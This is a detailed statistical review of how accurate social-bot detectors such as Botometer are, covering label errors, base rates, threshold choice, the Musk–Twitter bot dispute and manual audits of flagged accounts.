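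- In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people made 1,205 judgements about social media conversations and identified the human ones 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Conversations written by Llama 3 70B fooled them more often than those by GPT-4o.
- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people chatted in groups with humans and AI agents and judged who was who, with an accuracy of 0.721.
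- Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of any of six models, even small ones.

The Turing Hotel accuracy of 0.721 is the highest of the three, but it is misleading because labelling every participant an AI agent would have scored the same. People recognised 65.8% of the humans, but only half of the participants they judged to be human were human (precision 0.500). The number of AI agents they mistook for humans therefore equalled the number of humans they recognised, so they made as many errors in total as there were humans, the same number as labelling everyone an AI agent would produce. Balanced accuracy was about 0.70, so people did have some skill.

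Labelling is difficult partly because people look for clues that a bot's operator can remove. Participants in *When Detection Fails* (2025) expected AI-written tweets to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. These traits are typical of models that haven't been adapted to Twitter. Fine-tuning GPT-4o reduced even detection software's accuracy on its tweets by nearly 30 points.

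Participants in these experiments judged texts and conversations. Someone labelling an account can also see its profile, its contacts and when it posts, so labellers may do better than the participants. But labellers also judge far more items. TwiBot-20 needed 63,816 judgements in about 33 days. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 judgements in a row, though their participants made only about two each on average, so this finding must rest on a small minority of them.

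### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a detector is right about a share *a* of accounts and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, with no connection between the two kinds of error. The detector agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The table shows other combinations.

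| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Random label errors make a good detector look worse than it is. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector can score only 1 − e, apart from luck. If a detector scores 0.98 on a dataset, either very few labels are wrong or the detector reproduces the labeling errors.

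Solving the formula for true accuracy gives an estimate of (measured − e)/(1 − 2e). For BotRGCN on TwiBot-22, with a measured accuracy of 0.797 and a label error rate e of 0.095, the estimate is 0.87. This is probably too high, because BotRGCN is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the similar graph network that helped label the dataset.

A detector that makes the same mistakes as the labellers can score higher than a perfect one. For example, a dataset might contain 200 bots and 800 humans, and 100 of the humans might do little but retweet. If the labellers think that only bots behave like this, they will label those 100 people as bots, and one label in ten will be wrong even if they get everyone else right. Measured against these labels, a perfect detector would be 90% accurate, while a detector that made the same mistakes would be 100% accurate.

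A perfect detector differs from the labels on the 100 human retweeters mislabelled as bots, so it scores 0.90 on the 1,000 accounts. A second detector has learned to repeat the labellers' mistake. It flags 190 of the 200 bots, 90 of the retweeters and 20 of the other 700 humans. It matches the labels on 190 + 90 + 680 = 960 accounts and scores 0.96, but it classifies only 190 + 10 + 680 = 880 accounts correctly, a true accuracy of 0.88.

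Suppose another team labels the same 1,000 accounts. This team doesn't treat retweeting as a sign of a bot, but it does treat a missing profile picture as one, and it wrongly labels 100 of the other 700 humans as bots. If the second detector doesn't use profile pictures, it matches this team's labels on about 786 accounts.

| Detector | Score, first team's labels | True accuracy | Score, second team's labels |
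|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Learned the first team's habit | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The second detector's score falls by 17 points even though the accounts are the same. In a real cross-dataset test the accounts change as well, and the score alone doesn't show how much of a drop comes from that change.

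## What does an accuracy figure mean when few accounts are bots?

When few accounts are bots, a detector can be highly accurate even though most of the accounts it flags are people. For example, if 5% of accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans will flag about as many humans as bots. This problem is hard to see in many benchmarks because bots are so common in them.

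### From recall to precision

Let r be the detector's recall, f its false positive rate and b the base rate, the share of bots in the population. Correctly flagged bots then make up a share rb of all accounts, and wrongly flagged humans make up f(1 − b). Precision is therefore

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In a set of 10,000 accounts that includes 500 bots, the detector above flags 450 bots and 475 humans, so its precision is 450/925, or 49%. The table shows the results for other base rates.

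| Share of bots | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everyone human | Share of accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 15% | 76% | 94.25% | 85% | 17.75% |
| 5% | 49% | 94.75% | 95% | 9.25% |
| 1% | 15% | 94.95% | 99% | 5.85% |
| None | 0% | 95% | 100% | 5% |

As bots get rarer, the detector's accuracy rises slightly but its precision falls sharply. When 5% of accounts are bots, calling every account human is slightly more accurate than using the detector. The detector is still useful to someone who plans to check its results, since checking the 925 flagged accounts takes far less time than checking all 10,000. But a researcher who deletes the flagged accounts without checking them also removes 475 people, who may not be typical users.

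To reach 95% precision at a 5% base rate with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.25%. Most test sets are too small to confirm such a low rate. In a test set with 200 humans, a detector with that rate would produce an average of only 0.5 false positives.

An early version of Botometer gave a similar result. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) tested it on hand-labelled accounts and weighted the results to match a population of 14 million active English-language accounts. The detector was 86% accurate. The paper also estimated that 9% to 15% of these accounts were bots. If that estimate is right, labelling every account human would have been 85% to 91% accurate.

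### Counting flagged accounts

Many studies estimate how common bots are by counting the accounts that a detector flags. The flagged share is q = rb + f(1 − b), which for the invented detector is 5% when there are no bots and 9.25% when 5% of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a real case from a debate about masks, in which Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts (5.8%) and a manual check found no bots. For the invented detector, false positives and missed bots cancel out when a third of accounts are bots, and above that share the count is too low.

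Solving the equation for b gives a correction:

b = (q − f) / (r − f).

With q = 0.0925, this formula gives 0.0425/0.85 = 0.05, the true share. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. The correction is sometimes small. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, a classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons as vulnerable, and the corrected figure was 26.5% because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

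Correcting for a detector's errors can greatly change the estimated share of bots when that share is as low as studies usually report. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) compiles estimates of between 9% and 21%, with an average of about 12.5%. Ferrara considered them robust because the studies typically reported accuracies above 80% and often above 90%. But a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would flag 10% of accounts even if none were bots. If it flagged 12.5%, the corrected estimate would be about 3%.

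Ferrara's summary also mistakenly lists 99.4% as the accuracy for a study of the 2018 midterm elections. In the passage he quotes, 99.4% is the share of accounts without a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended.

### When the correction fails

The correction only works if r and f are right for the population being studied. Suppose a researcher measures f = 0.05 on a benchmark, then applies the detector to accounts that use a particular hashtag, where r is still 0.90. If none of these accounts are bots but the detector flags 10% of them, the corrected estimate is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5.9%. If 5% of the accounts are bots and the detector flags only 2% of the humans, it flags 6.4% of all the accounts and the corrected estimate is 1.6%.

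Varol and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.15 and a miss rate of 0.11, so r is 0.89. Applying the correction to their estimates of 15% and 9% gives zero and −8%, and the second figure is impossible. The way the team sampled accounts probably inflated the false positive rate. They drew 300 accounts for labelling from each tenth of the score range, so people with high scores were probably much more common in the sample than on Twitter. The error rates may also come from a different version of the model than the estimates.

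*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction to a program that compares reviews of scientific papers, and calls it "plausible but untested" that the program's error rates carry over to a new kind of comparison. Researchers have tested whether bot detectors' error rates carry over to new data, and often they don't. In the LOBO study, recall on unseen botnets ranged from 98% to less than 1%.

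Low recall also makes r − f small, so any error in q or f has a large effect on the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives an example from another field, in which a language model checks the work of AI agents and catches only about a fifth of their faults. If it flags 10% of cases, the true share of faulty cases could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its recall and false positive rate. If it flags none, one can infer almost nothing about how common the faults are.

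Even when the labelled accounts come from the right population, the measured f depends partly on which accounts happened to be sampled. If a researcher measures f = 0.05 on 200 humans, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. For the invented detector, a corrected estimate of 5% could then easily be 2% or 8%.

### Thresholds and the "complete automation probability"

Both r and f depend on the score threshold the user chooses, often 0.5. The Pew Research Center used a Botometer threshold of 0.43 in a 2018 study of links on Twitter. Pew's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* describes how small hand-coded samples supported this choice.

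The most accurate threshold depends on the share of bots in the sample used to choose it. To make the fewest errors, a detector should flag an account with features x only if

p(x given bot) · b > p(x given human) · (1 − b).

If half of all accounts are bots, an account is more likely to be a bot than a human when its features are more common among bots than among humans. If only 5% are bots, those features must be more than 19 times as common among bots. A threshold tuned on a balanced sample therefore flags far too many accounts when bots are rare.

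Calibration has the same limitation. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the accounts that score 0.80 are bots. Botometer version 3 calibrates its scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw scores to probabilities. These probabilities apply only to a population with the same mix of accounts as the training data.

To address this, Botometer's developers added the "complete automation probability", or CAP. As Yang and colleagues (2024) explain, it uses Bayes' rule to combine an account's score S with an assumed base rate of 15%:

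CAP = 0.15 · p(S given bot) / [0.15 · p(S given bot) + 0.85 · p(S given human)].

The two score distributions come from the training data. The next table shows how much the assumed base rate matters when scores are calibrated on a population that is half bots.

| Calibrated score | Probability at 50% bots | At 15% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 50% | 16% |

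CAP is more cautious than the ordinary score, but it is correct only where about 15% of accounts are bots and where bots and humans score much as they did in the training data. The 15% is the top of the range that Varol and colleagues published in 2017. They got that range by counting accounts that scored above a threshold, and CAP relies on that count even though they didn't correct it for errors.

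### Is measuring bots with a detector circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that this way of estimating the share of bots is circular. To choose the best threshold, researchers need to know how common bots are, which is what they want to measure. Those who expect many bots will choose a lower threshold than those who expect few, and so will find more. Keeping the default doesn't help, because that means assuming the same share of bots as in the data used to tune the detector.

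Gallwitz and Kreil illustrate this with the Botometer scores of 521,991 followers of German political parties. In May 2019, 67% scored above 0.5 and 51.8% above 0.76. Keller and Klinger had also used a threshold of 0.76 and reported that 9.9% of accounts exceeded it during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil saw no reason to think that the followers had changed that much. The same threshold can therefore give very different results, perhaps because Botometer had changed in the meantime.

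The argument is right about raw counts, but the correction doesn't require the researcher to know b in advance. Changing the threshold changes q, r and f together, and the corrected estimate stays the same. Here are three thresholds for an invented detector and a population with 5% bots:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.20 | 23.75% | 5% |
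| Middle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 9.25% | 5% |
| High | 0.60 | 0.01 | 3.95% | 5% |

So a poorly chosen threshold doesn't have to ruin the estimate. Gallwitz and Kreil reasonably say that counting unchecked results would work only if the features of bots and humans barely overlapped. But the circularity argument doesn't support their conclusion that there is little hope of Botometer or similar tools being of any value for estimating prevalence.

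In practice, though, their objection is still serious, because the correction needs r and f for the population in question, and measuring them requires labelling accounts from it. A random sample of 1,000 labelled accounts gives the share of bots directly, with a margin of about 1.4 points if the share is 5%, so the detector may seem unnecessary.

The detector can still make the labelling more efficient. The researcher could label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged accounts, then weight each group by its share of the population. With the middle threshold, this cuts the margin to about 0.7 points. The estimate depends on the labels, and the detector only helps decide which accounts to label.

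Researchers who can't label accounts have weaker options. Yang and colleagues advise against arbitrary thresholds and suggest either comparing the distribution of scores in two groups or repeating the analysis with several thresholds. In a case study in *Botometer 101* (2022), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reversed the ranking of the groups. Comparing distributions avoids choosing a threshold, but a difference may only mean that the detector gives higher scores to the humans in one group.

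### Musk, Twitter and the 5%

In 2022 the share of bots on Twitter became an issue in a lawsuit over Elon Musk's $44 billion deal to buy the company. Musk agreed to the deal in April and tried to withdraw in July, arguing among other things that Twitter had understated its number of false accounts. Twitter had estimated that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU) were false or spam accounts. mDAU counts accounts that log in and use Twitter on a given day, including those that only read.

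Twitter described how it made the estimate in its reply to Musk's counterclaims, published in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022). Each day it drew 100 of these accounts at random, about 9,000 per quarter, and several people reviewed them using public and private data. For a sample of 9,000 and a share of 5%, the margin of error is only about half a percentage point. Musk objected that 100 accounts a day was a tiny fraction of all users, but the margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample.

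The reviewers' mistakes are a more serious concern, because estimates made by people need the same correction as estimates made by programs. If the reviewers never flagged a genuine user but missed half of the false accounts, a reported 5% would mean that 10% of accounts were false. Twitter had warned in its filing that the estimate required "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher.

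Musk's side ran Botometer on data from Twitter and claimed that a third of "visible accounts" in early July, and at least 10% of monetizable daily active users, may have been false or spam. Twitter replied that he had measured a different population with a tool that had rated his own account a likely bot. According to Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle*, Musk's countersuit did not state the score threshold for counting an account as a bot. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, told the BBC that the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything", as quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

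The arithmetic supports Yang. If the threshold was low enough to flag 90% of bots and 30% of humans, and 5% of accounts were bots, the detector would flag 33% of all accounts (4.5% that were bots and 28.5% that were human). Musk's figure was therefore compatible with Twitter's, even if both sides had counted the same accounts and defined "bot" the same way.

They did not, as Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?*, pointed out. Twitter was counting false and spam accounts, while Botometer looks for automation, which Twitter allows for many purposes. To show how much the choice of population matters, Varol ran BotometerLite on accounts from an archive of tweets from the summer of 2021:

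| Accounts counted | Estimated share of bots |
|---|---|
| Those that still existed in 2022 | 8.6% |
| All, using their profiles at the time of the tweets | 16.6% |
| All, treating every deleted account as a bot | 19.9% |

Including deleted accounts nearly doubles the estimate, because Twitter had already removed many of the accounts that looked like bots. Varol suggests that Twitter's figure may be lower because mDAU counts people who read but don't tweet. If 16 of 100 accounts that tweet are bots and another 200 people log in just to read, bots make up 16 of 300 accounts, or 5.3%.

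This explains how the estimates could differ so much, but it doesn't show that any of them is right. Varol's figures are also uncorrected counts, and their reported margins of 0.2 to 0.3 points can't include the detector's systematic errors. He still considers the 2017 estimate of 9% to 15% reasonable given the new results, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates come from versions of Botometer and could share the same false positives. Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022, before a trial could test either side's figure.

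## What do account-by-account checks of detectors in use find?

Most accounts that Botometer flagged in published studies turned out to be people when researchers inspected them. Across four checks, researchers judged only six of 327 flagged accounts to be automated. They learned much less about the bots that Botometer misses, because only one check included accounts it had rated human.

### Botometer on known bots and humans

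Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that are mostly easy to classify. They expected it to do better on these than on the messier mix of accounts in a real study. Every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019, they collected scores from version 3 for five sets of accounts:

- 502 members of the US Congress
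- 516 members of the German parliament
- 928 "new bots", most of which say openly that they are bots and post in English
- 27 German-language bots
- 699 bots and 1,462 humans from a hand-labelled dataset that Botometer's developers had made and used as training data

Botometer's language-independent score separated the new bots from the US politicians well, with an AUC of 0.93. The AUC fell to 0.77 when the same bots were compared with German politicians, because the German politicians had higher scores than the Americans. Botometer's other score, which also uses features of English text, was worse at separating German politicians from German bots, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.76 for the language-independent score.

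Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied two thresholds from published studies: a score of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had used for followers of German parties, and a complete automation probability (CAP) of 0.25. The last column below is an approximation calculated from the other figures.

| Accounts | Threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
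|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | Score 0.76 | 59% | 20% | 2% |
| German politicians and new bots | Score 0.76 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| All five sets | CAP 0.25 | 55% | 29% | 4% |
| German politicians and new bots | CAP 0.25 | 30% | 18% | 7% |

Botometer wrongly flagged only a few percent of the humans, but it caught so few of the bots that its precision was still poor. Many of the new bots are creative projects rather than spam or propaganda, so recall on malicious bots could be different. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expect malicious bots to be harder to detect because they are designed to pass as human.

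The classification of some accounts also switched between bot and human during the three months. The next table shows the share of accounts that scored above a threshold on at least one day and below it on another.

| Accounts | Switched at score 0.76 | Switched at CAP 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Developers' hand-labelled bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
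| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Developers' hand-labelled humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Scores change because Botometer calculates them from an account's latest tweets, up to 200, and from recent tweets that mention it, so two teams scoring the same accounts a month apart would get somewhat different lists of bots. They would probably disagree less than the table suggests, since one unusual day in three months is enough for an account to count as having switched.

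Botometer's developers, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, replied in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020), which introduced version 4. They shared the concern about errors but thought that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser might have overestimated the false positives. Media teams often run politicians' accounts and schedule posts with software, so some of the accounts counted as human may be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found only one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts.

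The developers also objected that the test left out accounts Twitter had suspended, which could matter if Twitter and Botometer tend to catch the same bots. But nearly all the politicians and new bots still had usable accounts. In the hand-labelled dataset, about 15% of the bots and 16% of the humans were missing, so there is little sign that the test lost bots in particular.

### Three methods, three answers

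The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of threshold. Researchers compared three ways of finding bots among 122,884 accounts that had taken part in five political discussions in five Western democracies. They used Botometer, another classifier called Tweetbotornot, and a "heavy automation" rule that flags accounts that post a great deal. All three methods found bots in every discussion, but their results differed greatly.

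Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods test for different things. A rule about heavy posting can't flag an account that rarely posts, whereas Botometer often gives such accounts high scores. The researchers concluded that combining methods doesn't solve the problem. Two methods that agree on an account may be making the same mistake.

### The members of Congress

Gallwitz and Kreil had also tried Botometer on members of Congress, whose identity was beyond doubt. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 47% of those on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspected that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

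The two tests used different versions of Botometer. According to *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019), version 3 replaced version 2 on 11 May 2018. The new version had more features, calibrated scores and five more training datasets. One of these datasets contained 5,970 celebrity accounts, all labelled human, but the paper does not specify whether they included any members of Congress.

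Calibration could have caused part of the drop, because it moves scores up or down without changing their order. If many members of Congress had scores just above 0.5, a small shift would have moved them all below that threshold. But a general improvement should have helped other people too, and in May 2019 Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. There are no 2018 figures for these groups, so their rates may also have fallen, and the suspicion remains plausible but unproven. The celebrity dataset could also have helped without containing any members of Congress, if Botometer learned from it what the accounts of prominent people look like.

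Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues state that they added Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts to the training data for version 4, and *Botometer 101* lists 499 politicians and 875 bots from that source. Adding them was a sensible way to improve the tool, but a good result for the same politicians is no longer evidence of how well Botometer works on accounts outside its training data. It still made mistakes on very prominent accounts. In May 2022, it gave both of President Biden's accounts a score of 3.8 out of 5.

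### Looking at the flagged accounts

Because politicians and art bots are not typical of the accounts in a real study, Gallwitz and Kreil wanted to inspect accounts that published studies had counted as bots. Most researchers were reluctant to share their lists. Gallwitz and Kreil made their own list for the followers of German parties by repeating Keller and Klinger's analysis. Dunn and colleagues gave them the list from a study of whether bots had exposed American Twitter users to vaccine-critical tweets.

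Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the 270,572 flagged party followers by score and took every 2,500th account, which gave them 109. They looked at each account's posts, conversations, posting times and the apps it had posted from, and judged none of the accounts to be a bot.

More than a fifth of the accounts in the sample had posted only one tweet. One of them belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet gets close to the maximum score. Many other accounts had been inactive for months or years. Six had posted through games such as "8 Ball Pool", which often reward players for tweeting about their progress.

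Dunn's team had scored about 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, and 197,971 of them scored above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted these by account number and selected every 1,500th, for a sample of 132. Eleven no longer existed. Gallwitz and Kreil judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human, with no sign of automation.

Many of the 116 used their real names and had relevant jobs, among them a former director at the World Health Organization and several paediatricians. At least two accounts were in the data only because an appeal they had retweeted, for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, contained the word "vaccinations". The five accounts with some automation included a Dutch feed of science jobs, a bot that retweeted posts about green energy, and the account of a hospital doctor who used a service to post tweets. None of the five was trying to spread criticism of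 vaccines.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies whose researchers had checked Botometer's results themselves. He et al. (2021) examined a random sample of 500 accounts from the debate about masks, and Poddar et al. (2021) checked the flagged accounts in a study of opinions about vaccines. The one automated account among these shared articles from a personal blog.

| Study | Share of accounts flagged | Flagged accounts inspected | Judged automated |
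|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 51.8% | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweets (Dunn) | 3.9% | 121 | 5 |
| Mask debate (He) | 5.8% | 29 | 0 |
| Vaccine opinions (Poddar) | 10.1% | 68 | 1 |

### How many bots the checks could have missed

From these results, Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that Dunn's study counted about 190,000 humans as bots. Their best guess for the number of social bots among the German party followers is zero. The first estimate is fairly well supported, the second much less so.

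The main uncertainty in the vaccine study is the 11 missing accounts, some of which Twitter may have suspended for being bots. If all 11 were bots, 16 of the 132 sampled accounts (12%) were automated, and the estimate of wrongly flagged humans drops to about 174,000. Allowing for sampling error, the share of bots could then be as high as 19%. Even then, at least four in five flagged accounts were human, provided that the raters judged the other accounts correctly.

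It is also unlikely that all 11 were bots, because accounts disappear for many reasons. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, looked up 5,000 accounts that people had checked with Botometer between 2020 and 2023. By August 2026, 17.2% had been deleted or deactivated, and 12.1% had been suspended.

Finding no bots among 109 party followers is still consistent with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, or roughly 7,000 accounts. This limit assumes that the raters would recognise every bot. If they would recognise only half, it rises to about 5%, and if only one in five, to about 14%.

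The raters had better evidence for some accounts than for others. A paediatrician's account with a real name, a workplace and years of conversations is very unlikely to be a bot. An account with one tweet provides almost as little evidence to a rater as to Botometer. It could belong to someone who lost interest in Twitter, or it could be a fake follower supplied by a seller. Many researchers would count a fake follower as a bot, but it hardly fits Gallwitz and Kreil's narrower definition.

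They had also argued publicly for years that the threat from social bots was a myth, and they report no check by raters who didn't know Botometer's verdict. Mixing known bots into the samples would have shown how many the raters miss. However, they published the accounts with a comment on each, so readers can look for bots they overlooked, which few of the studies they criticise made possible.

The bigger gap in the estimate of zero bots is that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected none of the 251,419 party followers whom Botometer did not flag. They reasoned that if the flagged accounts include no bots, the others should include none either, as long as Botometer does no worse than random guessing.

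Their own figures give reason to doubt that condition. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the party followers, so flagging the same number of accounts at random would catch about 67% of any bots among them. But when they tested Botometer on known bots from the Botwiki collection in the same month, it rated 60.7% of them human, so it caught only about 39%. Because so many of the party followers were inactive, active bots like these would have been less likely than the average follower to get a high score. Any such bots among the followers would mostly be in the half that nobody inspected.

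The mask study doesn't have this gap, because it checked all 500 accounts, flagged or not, and found no bots. If up to about 0.6% of accounts in the debate were bots, a sample of that size could plausibly include none by chance. The result applies to only one debate, and it again depends on whether people can recognise a bot.

A detector's scores can contain some information even if most of the accounts it flags are human. When Elmas grouped the looked-up accounts by score, the share that had been suspended ranged from 6.5% to 23.3% across the groups, and it generally rose with the score before levelling off. This evidence is indirect because Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons besides automation, but it suggests that high-scoring accounts are more likely to break Twitter's rules in some way.

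### What Botometer's developers advise

*Botometer 101*, written by Botometer's developers, accuses some unnamed critics of cherry-picking small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist. The accusation is partly fair for lists such as the members of Congress, since anyone can search for a group that Botometer gets wrong. It is less fair for the samples of flagged accounts, because Gallwitz and Kreil took every 2,500th or 1,500th account from a full list.

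The choice of studies is easier to criticise, because Gallwitz and Kreil examined only two lists, while a search for Botometer and its old name returned 1,720 publications in May 2022. But they could hardly have drawn a random sample when only one team would share its data.

Botometer's developers agree with its critics that researchers should check the tool on their own data. *Botometer 101* recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the study by hand to find out whether Botometer is useful there, and then to choose a threshold. It also advises researchers to score accounts right after collecting the tweets, to use the score that suits the language, and not to compare scores from different versions. Yang and colleagues (2024) go further and say the best solution for unfamiliar accounts is to label some of them and train a new classifier.

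The guide could mislead users when it says that if 10% of the accounts above a threshold are human, using that threshold gives "a false positive rate of 10%". That 10% is the share of flagged accounts that are human, whereas the false positive rate is the share of humans who are flagged. In Dunn's study, Botometer flagged less than 4% of the humans, yet about nine in ten flagged accounts were human. A researcher who confuses the two measures could take the low first figure to mean that nearly all the flagged accounts were bots.

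Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking accounts that the detector rated human as well as those it flagged, repeating the scoring over time, and publishing the account ID numbers. They disagree with the developers' advice to compare groups by their score distributions, because the all-human groups in their own study had quite different distributions.

### Which findings depend on the detector

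Counts of bots depend most directly on the detector's accuracy. Using Botometer, Keller and Klinger reported that the share of social bots among German party followers rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. If the campaign brought in new users who had tweeted only once or twice, Botometer would have reported a rise even if no bots had joined. Bessi and Ferrara also used Botometer to estimate that social bots wrote 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election.

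The Pew Research Center (2018) used Botometer to estimate that automated accounts had posted two thirds of the tweeted links to popular websites. This figure is harder to judge from the checks above. Pew counted tweets rather than accounts, so a few very busy accounts may affect the estimate more than thousands of quiet ones. Pew also defined bots more broadly than Gallwitz and Kreil, including any account that posts automatically. Testing the estimate would require inspecting the accounts that posted most of the links.

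Many later studies kept the same method. *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, which covers the COVID-19 pandemic, labels every account with a score above 0.5 a social bot. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* also applies a threshold and cites the AUC of 0.99 for Botometer version 4 as a sign of very high accuracy. It acknowledges that others have found the scores imprecise. That AUC comes from cross-validation on Botometer's training datasets, not from accounts in a pandemic debate.

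False positives don't undermine every conclusion. Dunn's team concluded that bots played only a limited role in spreading vaccine-critical tweets. If most of the accounts they counted as bots were people, the bots they caught played an even smaller role. Only bots that Botometer missed could overturn the conclusion.

Other researchers use a detector to remove bots before studying human behaviour, but this can also remove people who aren't typical users. He et al. found that many of the flagged accounts in the mask debate belonged to very active users, and in the vaccine study a filter would have removed doctors and health organisations.

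A filter may also miss most of the bots. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's resampled population, deleting every account with a score above 0.76 would lower the share of bots from 15% to only about 13%.

One of the most prominent studies that used Botometer, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) in *Science*, concluded that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter because of humans, not bots. Errors in Botometer can affect this explanation because it depends on telling humans from bots. They can't affect the finding that false news spread faster, since measuring that doesn't require a detector.

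A useful test for such studies is to run the analysis with and without the flagged accounts. If the result stays the same, the flagged accounts can't be responsible for it, whether they are bots or people. But any bots the detector missed are in the data both times, so they could still have produced the result.

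## How do changes in bots, platforms and data over time affect accuracy?

Detectors often do worse on newer bots than on those they trained on, but researchers can rarely tell how much of the drop is due to time, because newer datasets usually also contain different types of bots, collected in different ways. The platforms change too, and many of the accounts needed for a fair comparison disappear.

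### Spambots that looked like people

The best-known evidence that bots have changed comes from Cresci and colleagues, who compared the "social spambots" in cresci-2017 with cruder, "traditional" ones. The social spambots that retweeted a candidate in Rome had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers. They posted song lyrics and quotations between retweets, and dozens of people tried to start conversations with them.

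The team asked 247 crowdworkers to classify 4,428 accounts and collected three answers for each. The majority answer was correct for 91% of the traditional spambots and 92% of the humans, but only 24% of the social spambots. The way crowdworkers were screened may explain part of this gap. They had to get more than 70% of a set of test questions right, and the only bots in those questions were traditional spambots, so the team selected people who could recognise the older type.

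Detectors had trouble too. The table shows the share of bots that each method caught in two groups of social spambots.

| Method | Retweeters in Rome | Amazon advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, the original Botometer | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Supervised classifier by Chao Yang and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Clustering, mostly by the text of tweets | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 0.94 | 0.94 |
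| Digital DNA, the team's own method | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Chao Yang's team designed their classifier for bots that had evolved to avoid detection, but it still missed most of the social spambots. The last two methods look for groups of similar accounts, and they did much better. But Cresci's team had also labelled the social spambots by comparing accounts with one another, so these methods used much the same evidence as the labellers. The test also left out the largest group, the app promoters, and digital DNA later did badly on them.

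The social spambots weren't clearly newer either. On average, the Amazon advertisers' accounts were created in 2011, while those of a group of traditional spambots that posted scam links were created in 2014. Twitter had suspended 99% of the scam accounts and less than 5% of each group of social spambots. So the study is good evidence that some bots are much harder to recognise than others, but weaker evidence that bots became harder to recognise over time.

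A later survey, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020), summarised these results as platforms removing about 5% of newer bots and 60% of older ones. The 60% mostly reflects the fake followers, which made up 92% of the older accounts that had disappeared. Of 1,000 spammers with an average creation year of 2009, 89% were still on the platform.

### Retweets for sale

Some bots lack the signs that detectors look for. In *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) studied accounts that had sold their retweets. Golbeck had earlier created a Twitter account with no followers, posted deliberately dull tweets and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. Any account that retweeted them was almost certainly working for a vendor, regardless of how it looked.

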